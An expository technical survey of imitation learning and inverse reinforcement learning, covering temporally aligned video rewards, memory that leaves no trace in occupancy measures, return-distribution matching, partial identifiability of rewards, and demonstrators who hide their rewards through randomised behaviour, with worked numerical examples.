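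Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, study learners that have only one video of a task. A common approach treats the learner's run and the video as two distributions, each with equal weight on its frames. It then uses optimal transport to match the learner's frames to the video's frames so that the total distance between matched images is as small as possible. The reward for each learner frame is the negative of its share of that distance.

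This calculation doesn't depend on when the agent visits each state. In Huey and colleagues' counterexample, the demonstrator moves clockwise through a series of subgoals on a small grid. An agent that visits the same subgoals anticlockwise gets the same reward as the demonstrator. Counting state-action pairs would reveal this particular error, because the two agents leave the cells in different directions, but a video doesn't record actions.

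Two earlier methods take time into account. Dynamic time warping, which comes from speech recognition, matches the first frames to each other and the last frames to each other, and keeps the matches in between in order, but it can match any number of the learner's frames to the same video frame. TemporalOT, from 2024, only matches frames that occur at about the same point in the run and the video, so each video frame gets an equal share of the learner's time.

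Huey and colleagues show that with dynamic time warping, an agent that gets stuck at the second subgoal can get the same reward as one that completes the task. They also show that with TemporalOT, an agent that spends too long on the early subgoals and runs out of time can get a higher reward than one that finishes.

Both failures occur even in a corridor. Suppose the video's three frames show the demonstrator in cells 0, 1 and 5. The task is to reach cell 5. The learner starts in cell 0, can move one cell per step, and has nine frames. The table gives the total distance under dynamic time warping and under a strict version of TemporalOT that assigns exactly three of the learner's frames to each video frame. A lower distance means a higher reward.

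| Learner's cells | Reaches cell 5 | Distance, time warping | Distance, strict TemporalOT | Ordered-coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 4 | 12 | 4.57 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | 4 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | 4 | 6 | 0.62 |

Dynamic time warping gives all three runs the same score. The successful agent has to cross cells 2, 3 and 4, which are not in the video and add 1, 2 and 1 to its total distance. The agent that stays in cell 1 adds nothing until its last frame, which must match cell 5 and adds 4. Strict TemporalOT scores the third agent highest because it spends three frames in cell 0 and three in cell 1, as the equal shares require.

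The last column is the reward that Huey and colleagues propose, called ORCA (ordered coverage alignment). It starts with a score for how well the learner's frame $o_t$ matches video frame $\tilde o_j$,

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d(o_t, \tilde o_j)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The table uses $\lambda = 1$. The score is 1 for a perfect match. The algorithm then computes how well the learner has covered the first $j$ video frames, in order, by time $t$:

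$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\}$$

The first term in the maximum lets the learner keep credit for a subgoal after moving on. The second means that matching frame $j$ earns little unless the learner has already covered the earlier frames. The reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,\tilde T - 1}P_{t,\tilde T}$, where $\tilde T$ is the number of video frames. To get the full reward, the learner must have covered everything before the last frame and be in the final position now. In the corridor, the successful agent gets a reward of 1 in each of its last four frames, while the other two never reach the final position.

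Huey and colleagues tested this reward on ten tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each learner had one demonstration video, in which everything after the first fifth ran five to ten times too fast. The score was the number of time steps the robot spent with the task completed, as a fraction of the demonstrator's number. They also used four tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to move its arms into a given pose without falling over. These tasks had no demonstrator, so they made videos by interpolating between the starting pose and the goal. The score on these tasks was the number of time steps, out of 120, that the humanoid spent in the right pose.

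| Reward | Meta-world | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| TemporalOT, the best frame-level method | 0.11 | 6.55 |
| ORCA after pretraining on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 43.3 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 62.9 |

On Meta-world, plain optimal transport scored 0.04 and dynamic time warping 0.01. A simple hand-written reward, which marks each subgoal as complete when the learner gets close enough and then moves on to the next, scored 0.16. So tracking progress beats the more elaborate frame-level methods, although ORCA does much better still.

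Pretraining on TemporalOT helps with a weakness of ORCA. In one task, the robot has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. Without pretraining, the learner pushed the bottle with its arm, because the arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the early frames. Pretraining makes the robot spend some time on every subgoal first. When the videos ran at the right speed, this raised ORCA's score from 0.33 to 0.57. On the humanoid, TemporalOT almost always failed, so pretraining on it only wasted time.

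These experiments varied the speed of the videos but not the order of the steps, so they are strong evidence that frame-level rewards fail when the timing is misaligned, but weaker evidence about how often learners do things in the wrong order. ORCA also treats the order in the video as essential, even if the demonstrator could have done the steps in another order. It fails if the video contains a position that the learner can't reach.

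Recording the actions doesn't always preserve order either. Suppose a nurse returns to the corridor after every task and alternates between the sink and a patient, starting with either at random. A learner instead picks one of the two by coin flip each time. At each visit to the corridor, both go to the sink with probability 1/2, so their occupancy measures are identical for any discount factor. But the nurse always washes between patients, while the learner half the time goes from one patient to the next without washing.

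### Correlation across time

The nurse's choices depend on each other, and the learner's don't. We can see how much this matters with two rounds and two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. There is no discounting. Consider three ways to choose:

| How the agent chooses | Mean return | Average of the worst half of runs | Both rounds bad | Value if two bad rounds cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
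| One coin flip for both rounds | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −4 |
| A fresh flip in each round | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | −1.5 |
| Exactly one good action, in a random round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the agent takes the good action with probability 1/2 in each round, so the occupancy measures are identical. The mean return is also identical under any reward that depends only on the round and the action. A penalty of 10 for two bad rounds depends on both actions together, so it is not a reward of that kind. The last column is the mean return of 1 minus 10 times the probability of two bad rounds.

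Such costs are common. Missing one dose of a medicine may do no harm, but missing two in a row can, and a backup system protects against a single failure but not two at once.

Suppose the demonstrator takes exactly one good action in every run, and the good and bad actions appear equally often in each round. Maximum causal entropy IRL then gives both actions the same reward. An agent that optimises this reward has no reason to prefer either action, so it could take the bad one twice in every run, for a true value of −10.

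### Why memory leaves no trace in the counts

Only the second agent in the table can act without memory. The others have to remember the first round, or the coin flip that decided it. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some Markov policy, i.e. one without memory, so we can never detect this kind of memory from occupancy measures. In a discounted task, the Markov policy is stationary, and we get it as before, by dividing each state-action pair's count by its state's count.

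If the task has a fixed number of steps, the same division works with separate counts for each step, and the Markov policy may also depend on the time step.

The argument is short when there are finitely many states and actions. The flow condition on visit counts holds even for an agent with memory, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The division turns these counts into a stationary policy. With discounting, the flow condition for a given stationary policy has exactly one solution, which is that policy's visit counts. The original counts satisfy the condition for the new policy, so they are also the new policy's counts.

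Laroche and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved this simple case before. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) attributes the result for discounted problems to earlier work, including a 1997 book by Piunovskiy. Laroche and colleagues add a version that also covers tasks without discounting, as long as the visit counts satisfy a condition that rules out certain infinite totals. They show that the result can fail without this condition.

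Their example of the construction has a single state and two actions, one that continues the run and one that ends it. We can think of it as a pump that either gives another dose or stops, with a state that doesn't record how many doses the patient has had. The demonstrator always gives three doses and then stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted count is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ for doses and $0.729$ for stopping. The Markov policy therefore gives another dose with probability

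$$\frac{2.71}{2.71 + 0.729} = 0.788$$

Its discounted counts match the demonstrator's exactly, but 21 per cent of patients get no dose, only 10 per cent get three, and 9 per cent get ten or more. The average number of doses is also wrong, at 3.7, because the match doesn't extend to undiscounted counts. Laroche and colleagues prove that any run the demonstrator can produce is also possible under the Markov policy, but the pump example shows that the Markov policy can also produce runs the demonstrator can't.

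The theorem also applies to pooled data. Suppose the demonstrations in the two-round example come from two people, one who always takes the good action and one who always takes the bad one. Choosing one of them at random for each run is the same as flipping one coin for both rounds. A Markov learner that matches the pooled counts flips a separate coin for each round, so some of its runs mix good and bad actions, which neither person's runs do.

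This theorem is the usual justification for learning Markov policies, because it guarantees that they can match any demonstrator's counts and therefore the mean return. It also implies that the counts contain no information about how the demonstrator's next action depended on what had already happened.

### Matching the spread of returns

Researchers first treated this problem as one of risk. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared 250 runs of GAIL's policies with 250 runs of the demonstrators on two simulated robots, and GAIL's policies had very bad runs more often. They measured this with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs. It was much higher for GAIL than for the demonstrators on most of five tasks. Their own method adds the CVaR to GAIL's objective, which they report leads to fewer extreme runs. However, the comparison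 between GAIL and the demonstrators doesn't show that visit counts were the cause, because GAIL matches the counts only approximately and the remaining errors could also produce bad runs.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) argue in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that two policies with close occupancy measures can still have very different CVaRs. The two-round example is an extreme case, in which the counts are equal but the average of the worst half of runs can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Their method compares many sets of visit counts instead of one, each computed with the runs weighted differently. If the designer cares about the worst half of runs, for example, the method considers every weighting that gives no run more than twice its usual share.

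This does separate the agents in the table. If one coin flip decides both rounds, half the runs have two bad actions. Doubling the weight of those runs and giving the rest zero weight produces counts that contain only bad actions. No reweighting can produce these counts if the agent takes exactly one good action in every run.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that the mean and a single CVaR describe only a small part of how returns vary, and that both earlier methods look for a Markov policy, which may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. They propose matching the whole distribution of returns. Most of the paper assumes that the demonstrator's reward function is known, so the method copies the demonstrator's attitude to risk and doesn't infer a reward.

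They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If two return distributions are within $\epsilon$ of each other, their means are also within $\epsilon$, the averages of their worst tenth of runs are within $10\epsilon$, and their variances are close.

Their example of what Markov policies can't do has three steps. The first step gives no reward and moves the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In the second step, one of these states gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Both lead to the same third state, where the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1. The demonstrator always chooses the reward it didn't get in the second step, so its return is 1 in every run.

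A Markov policy can't do this, because the third state is the same whatever happened before. If it chooses 0 with probability $p$, its return is 0 with probability $p/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$, and 2 with probability $(1-p)/2$. The demonstrator's return is always 1, so the Wasserstein distance is

$$\frac{p}{2}\times 1 + \frac{1-p}{2}\times 1 = \frac12$$

for every $p$. With $p = 1/2$, the policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure and its mean return exactly, and the distance is still 0.5.

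Lazzati and Metelli show that it is enough for the learner to remember the reward collected so far. If we add this running total to the state, the theorem about Markov policies applies to the enlarged state. So some policy that uses only the state, the time step and the running total matches the demonstrator's counts for all three together. It also matches the final returns, because the running total up to the last step and the last state and action determine each return.

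The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round every reward to a multiple of $\theta$. In a task with $H$ steps, this adds an error of at most $H\theta$. They give two algorithms:

- RS-BC works without knowledge of the environment. For each time step, state and rounded running total, it counts how often the demonstrator took each action, and it acts in the same proportions. If the demonstrations contain no example, it chooses at random.
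- RS-KT needs to know the transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the data and then uses a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest.

The number of demonstrations that suffices for RS-KT grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, since the learner only has to estimate a distribution of single numbers. For RS-BC, the bound grows with the number of states, the number of actions and $H^6/\epsilon^3$.

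They tested the algorithms on 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The baselines were behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's action frequencies in each state, and MIMIC-MD, an existing method that uses the transition probabilities. Both learn Markov policies. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the learner's returns and the demonstrator's.

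| Demonstrator and rounding | Runs | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, $\theta = 0.05$ | 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| With memory, $\theta = 0.05$ | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| With memory, $\theta = 0.5$ | 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Markov, $\theta = 0.05$ | 20 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Markov, $\theta = 0.05$ | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

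When the demonstrator has memory, the Markov learners barely improve after the first few hundred runs. Coarse rounding removes RS-KT's advantage. When the demonstrator has no memory, ordinary cloning is best because it has less to estimate and the running total wouldn't help.

In a larger test with 300 states and five actions, RS-BC and cloning still had errors of 0.166 and 0.174 after 10,000 runs. RS-KT's linear program would have taken too long to solve, so Lazzati and Metelli measured only its estimate of the demonstrator's return distribution. The estimate was off by 0.008, which limits RS-KT's error to about twice that.

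These results come from small random environments with simulated demonstrators, so they don't show how much memory matters in human demonstrations. Matching returns also ignores the order of rewards, because a return is only a total. In the two-round example, an agent that always takes the good action first and the bad one second has the same return distribution as the agent that takes its one good action in a random round. Matching returns can't distinguish the two, even if the second round is the one that matters.

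If the reward is unknown, the learner can try to match the return distributions for all possible rewards at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this takes a reasonable number of demonstrations if the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

### When nothing relevant is lost

Someone who relies on visit counts can reasonably reply that these examples only show that the designer chose the wrong state. If it matters whether the nurse has washed since the last patient, the state should include that. If the true reward depends only on the current state and action, and only the average return matters, the occupancy measure determines everything of interest. Memory isn't needed for the best average either, since some Markov policy is always optimal in the standard model.

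This works whenever the designer knows which part of the past matters. In the two-round example, we can add the first action to the second-round state. The expected number of times a bad action follows a bad action is then 1/2, 1/4 and 0 for the three agents, so their counts no longer match. For the nurse, a single yes-or-no entry is enough. It at most doubles the number of states, and by the earlier worst-case estimate it doubles the number of demonstrations the learner needs.

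If the designer doesn't know what matters, the safe choice is to put the entire history into the state. With two states and two actions, an agent can have up to 256 different histories before its fifth action, and about 275 billion before its twentieth. Most of these histories will never occur in the data.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations any algorithm needs to match a demonstrator's distribution over entire runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the algorithm knows the environment perfectly. For some demonstrators with memory, $(S-1)^{H-1} - 1$ demonstrations are not enough, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. With 11 states and six steps, that is 99,999 demonstrations. The expected error is still at least 0.37 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 means that the two distributions have no runs in common.

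## Which rewards fit the same demonstrations

Even if a learner avoids all of these problems and knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state, it has to choose among many rewards that would have led to the same behaviour. When this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

For example, a courier can take the main road, which has a reward of 0, or a shortcut that floods on 10 per cent of days. Either choice ends the run. The true reward for the shortcut is 2 on dry days and −8 on flood days. The courier chooses before knowing whether the shortcut is flooded, so any other shortcut rewards with the same average lead to the same choice.

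| Reward | Dry | Flooded | Average with floods on 10% of days | Average with floods on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Learned | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

With the usual weather, the shortcut scores exactly 1 higher than the main road under both rewards. If a drain collapses and the shortcut floods on half of all days, the main road scores higher under the true reward, but the shortcut's lead under the learned reward grows. An agent that optimises the learned reward then has an average return of −3.

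Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general framework for such cases. Any source of data sorts the possible rewards into groups, so that all the rewards in a group would produce exactly the same data. With enough data, the learner can find the right group, but not the true reward within it. This does no harm if every member of the group would serve the intended purpose equally well. If $f(R)$ is the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ is the result of using $R$, the condition for safe use is

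$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Planning the courier's route for the usual weather meets this condition, and planning it after the drain collapses does not.

Matching the demonstrator's features or visit counts perfectly can't narrow down the reward more than knowing the demonstrator's policy would, because the policy determines those statistics.

### Three changes that behaviour can hide

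Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes to a reward that don't affect the data. Three of these changes are especially important.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]$$

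The courier's two rewards differ in this way. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an impossible outcome, because that outcome has zero weight in the average.

Potential shaping, which dates from 1999, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose cell 5 in the five-cell world has a potential of 10, the other cells have 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering cell 5 then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The agent leaves one step later, so discounting reduces the penalty to 9 and the two cancel. Over a whole run, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the run starts, so shaping doesn't change which policies are better.

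If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner can't detect any of these three changes, or any other change that leaves the same actions optimal, such as replacing the true rewards of the five cells with 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more because it makes mistakes, and makes them less often when they lose more return. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how consistent the demonstrator is. With $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards, it goes right from cell 2 in 92 per cent of cases. With the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, it does so in only 65 per cent, so the learner can tell the two sets of rewards apart.

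Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, and that the same holds for the maximum causal entropy policy. Larger rewards make the demonstrator more consistent, so the learner can infer the rewards' scale, but only if it knows $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the courier takes the shortcut on 73 per cent of days, and doubling the rewards would raise this to 88 per cent.

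Shaping and redistribution don't change how policies rank in the original environment, so a learner with unlimited data from either kind of noisy demonstrator can work out the full ranking. An optimal demonstrator generally reveals only which policies are best. Recorded runs can reveal even less, because an optimal demonstrator may never visit some states. The rewards in those states could be almost anything, as long as they don't make the states worth visiting.

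### After the environment changes

Potential shaping remains harmless if only the transition probabilities change, because the bonus for arriving in a cell and the discounted penalty for leaving it still cancel. They no longer cancel if the discount factor changes. With $\gamma = 0.91$, the bonus for arriving in cell 5 is still 9, but the discounted penalty for leaving is 9.1, so each visit loses 0.1. If the potential were 1,000 instead of 10, each visit would lose 10, far more than any true reward in that world.

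Redistribution is a problem when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose outcome probabilities change, its average learned reward can take any value in the new environment.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, scale both rewards to the same size, and compare what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, every group of rewards that fit the same demonstrations contains two whose distance in the new environment is 1 or as close to 1 as you like. The same holds after a change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens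 next.

This is a worst case, and a small change does much damage only when the learned rewards are extreme. Suppose the risk of flooding rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. The true reward still favours the shortcut by 0.9. A learned reward of 12 for dry days and −98 for flood days averages 1 before the change and −0.1 after it, so it now favours the main road. But if the designer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, this change in risk can shift the average by at most 0.2.

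Skalse and colleagues point out that their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states. This restriction wouldn't help the courier, because the learner would give the shortcut a fixed reward of 1 and still recommend it after the drain collapses.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

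So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses actions. In practice, the learner has to guess, and Skalse and Abate work out which wrong guesses still lead to a good reward. Which ones do depends on whether the learner needs only the best policies or the full ranking of policies. These results assume that the learner has the correct transition probabilities and discount factor.

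| Learner's assumption | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; even a correct assumption generally isn't enough |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

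For someone who only wants a good policy, assuming Boltzmann rationality is the most robust to errors about how the demonstrator behaves. But it isn't robust to a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, even though the two models look similar. Suppose a door on the left leads to a single exit worth 1, and a door on the right leads to a room with ten exits worth 0.5 each. Ignoring discounting, the left door is better. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator also values having choices, so the right door is worth $0.5 + \ln 10 \approx 2.80$ to it, and it goes right 86 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ concludes that the exits on the right are worth 2.80 each if the one on the left is worth 1.

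Assuming the wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose an operator can service a machine once, for an immediate reward of −10 and a reward of 0.06 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rewards total $0.06 \times 99 = 5.94$, so servicing has a net value of −4.06. A Boltzmann-rational operator with $\beta = 1$ services the machine only 1.7 per cent of the time.

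The learner knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99, so all later steps together have a weight of 49 instead of 99. To explain the same behaviour, the learner has to infer a benefit of $5.94/49 = 0.121$ per step, about twice the true value. If this reward is later used with the correct discount factor, the benefits appear to be worth 12, which reverses the decision and makes the agent always service the machine.

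Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned reward and the true one will be less than 0.5. They find this especially surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses route A over route B 50.25 per cent of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time if A is worse by 0.01. A learner whose estimate of this frequency is off by half a percentage point could therefore infer the opposite preference. This happens only when the rewards are so small that the demonstrator acts almost at random, and Skalse and Abate suggest a minimum reward size as a natural restriction.

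These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Skalse and Abate also mention 2021 experiments by Chan and others, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them.

### What several environments can identify

If one environment leaves too many candidates, the learner can watch the same demonstrator, or others with the same reward, in a second one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start by describing everything that a single environment leaves open. They assume a maximum causal entropy demonstrator and a reward that depends on state and action. A reward then fits the policy $\pi$ exactly when it has the form

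$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on randomness. The function $v(s)$ is the value of each state to the demonstrator, and the learner can choose it freely. With $\lambda = 1$ and $v = 0$, the formula gives $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the record of habits that also came up with occupancy matching.

This freedom exists because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. On the 128 by 128 grid with four moves, the reward consists of 65,536 numbers. The policy provides only three independent numbers per cell, because the four move probabilities sum to 1. This leaves 16,384 numbers undetermined, one for each cell.

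A second environment, or a second discount factor, gives the learner another set of equations for the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The machine operator shows how this works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the operator's choices reveal that servicing is worth −4.06, and with 0.98 they reveal that it is worth −7.06. If $c$ is the cost and $b$ the benefit per step, then

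$$99b - c = -4.06, \qquad 49b - c = -7.06$$

Subtracting gives $50b = 3$, so $b = 0.06$ and $c = 10$. The learner no longer needs the cost in advance, but it does need both discount factors.

The courier's reward depends on the next state, so the formula above doesn't cover it, but the same idea works. If the learner also watches the courier when the shortcut floods on half the days, it has two equations for the two unknown rewards, and the only solution is 2 for dry days and −8 for flood days. Watching the courier after only the main road changes would not help, because it would add no information about floods.

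In practice, the two environments have to differ a lot. To find the difference between the courier's two rewards, the learner divides the change in the shortcut's average value by the change in the risk of flooding. If its estimate of the change in value is off by 0.1, the error in the result is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ when it compares risks of 10 and 50 per cent, but $0.1/0.01 = 10$ when it compares risks of 10 and 11 per cent.

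*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked matrix-rank condition that holds exactly when several demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant. It extends the analysis to rewards that are weighted sums of features and to cases where the learner knows the transition probabilities only approximately. It also describes when data that don't identify the reward are still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

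The learner may even be able to design the environments itself. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner that can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as far as theoretically possible. If the learner can choose only from a fixed list of environments, a greedy selection is close to the best one. The fixed list is the more realistic case, because few real demonstrators would let a learner change their environment freely.

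### Maximising a reward or minimising its opposite

All these methods rely on an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner and ask whether behaviour can reveal the planner and the reward together. They show that it can't. Here are four combinations that all lead to the right-going policy in the five-cell world:

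| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Minimises the return | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 |
| Goes right whenever possible, whatever the reward | Any |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that the demonstrator takes, 0 for all others |

A planner that ignores the reward can fit the demonstrations under any reward, so the demonstrations rule out no rewards unless we make assumptions about the planner. A planner that minimises reward is more troubling, because it fits the demonstrations when paired with the negative of the true reward, under which the demonstrator's policy has the lowest possible return.

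A second environment can't distinguish an agent that maximises $R$ from one that minimises $-R$, because the two make the same choices in every environment and with every discount factor. More data can't distinguish them either, because if one explanation seems ten times as likely as the other before the learner sees any behaviour, it will always seem ten times as likely. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two physical theories that make the same predictions. The choice between the theories has no practical importance, but the choice between $R$ and $-R$ matters a great deal, because an agent that maximises $-R$ does the opposite of what one that maximises $R$ would do.

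Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when several combinations of planner and reward fit equally well, choosing the simplest doesn't work as a way to find the right one. They measure a combination's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. The last two rows of the table come close to this minimum, since a short program can build them from the policy. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases is likely to be longer. Turning any combination into its opposite takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer $R$ to $-R$.

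The argument is not a complete proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right combination is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

Armstrong and Mindermann would accept the common-sense claim that nobody minimises their own reward, but they would call it a normative assumption, which the learner needs and can't get from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions. Researchers could build these into the learner, and some have already modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In 2019, Shah and others tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but according to Skalse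 and Abate, Shah and others ran into significant practical difficulties.

Other kinds of data may help too. For example, unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, if the people comparing them make mistakes in exactly the way the learner assumes. But the learner has to assume that people usually choose the piece they prefer, because someone who always chose the worse one would produce the same comparisons as someone with the opposite reward. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data narrows down the reward if each can separate some rewards that the other can't.

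A demonstrator who is pretending gives another combination of planner and reward that fits the same demonstrations. Suppose a cashier wants to steal from the till but behaves honestly while a camera is on. Her planner turns a thief's reward into honest behaviour, so her recordings look the same as an honest cashier's. This case is easier than the one with $R$ and $-R$ in one respect, because the two cashiers would behave differently with the camera off. But the learner has only recordings made with the camera on, and more of them would not help. The usual assumption that people pursue what they want doesn't help either, because behaving honestly on camera is part of the thief's plan to get what she wants.

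## Demonstrators who choose behaviour to mislead

The cashier hides a goal that she shouldn't have, but people also have good reasons to keep a reward private. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, give the example of forest rangers, who patrol where the animals are. Poachers can watch the patrols and use IRL to learn where to hunt. In this section, the true reward is the demonstrator's own, and the learner is an observer whom the demonstrator doesn't want to help.

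Matching the ranger's visits would only teach a poacher to patrol as well as she does, so he needs the reward itself.

Chirra and colleagues follow the military theorists Bell and Whaley in distinguishing hiding the truth from showing something false. A ranger can hide the truth by making her patrols more random, so that an observer learns less from each one, or show something false by spending time in places of little value to make them look valuable.

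### Randomness gives the ranking away

In 2006, Paruchuri and others proposed a method of hiding. The ranger sets a floor $E_{\min}$, the lowest return she will accept, and otherwise acts as randomly as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi) \ge E_{\min}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal entropy. Eighteen years later, Paruchuri is one of the three authors who prove that the method fails against an observer that uses maximum causal entropy IRL. As long as the floor is higher than the return from acting completely at random, the observer recovers a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The proof has three steps.

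1. Replace the floor with a bonus for return. Causal entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure and return is a linear one, so for some weight $\lambda^*$ the ranger's policy also solves the problem without a floor:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \big[\lambda^* G(\pi) + \mathcal{H}(\pi)\big]$$

This makes it the maximum causal entropy policy for the true reward multiplied by $\lambda^*$. The weight $\lambda^*$ is positive because the ranger has to give up some randomness to reach the floor.

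2. The observer looks for a reward $\tilde R$ whose maximum causal entropy policy has the occupancy measure that it observed. If it finds one, the ranger's policy is also the maximum causal entropy policy for $\tilde R$.

3. Two rewards with the same maximum causal entropy policy rank all policies alike, as Skalse and Abate showed, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its ranking. So $\tilde R$ and the true reward give the same ranking.

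For example, suppose a ranger visits one of three waterholes each day. The north waterhole is worth 2, the east one 1 and the south one 0. Always going north gives an average return of 2, and choosing at random gives 1. The table shows the most random patrols for two floors on the average return, and the rewards that the observer infers if it sets the south waterhole's reward to 0.

| Waterhole | True reward | Share of patrols, floor 1.5 | Inferred reward | Share of patrols, floor 1.1 | Inferred reward |
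|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 61.6% | 1.67 | 38.5% | 0.30 |
| East | 1 | 26.8% | 0.83 | 33.1% | 0.15 |
| South | 0 | 11.6% | 0 | 28.5% | 0 |

Lowering the floor shrinks the inferred rewards, but the north waterhole is still worth twice as much as the east one. A ranger who always went north would reveal less, because the observer couldn't tell whether east was better than south.

### What the proof takes for granted

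The observer must be able to consider every possible reward. A poacher who records only whether a patrol went north can't rank the other two waterholes, however long he watches.

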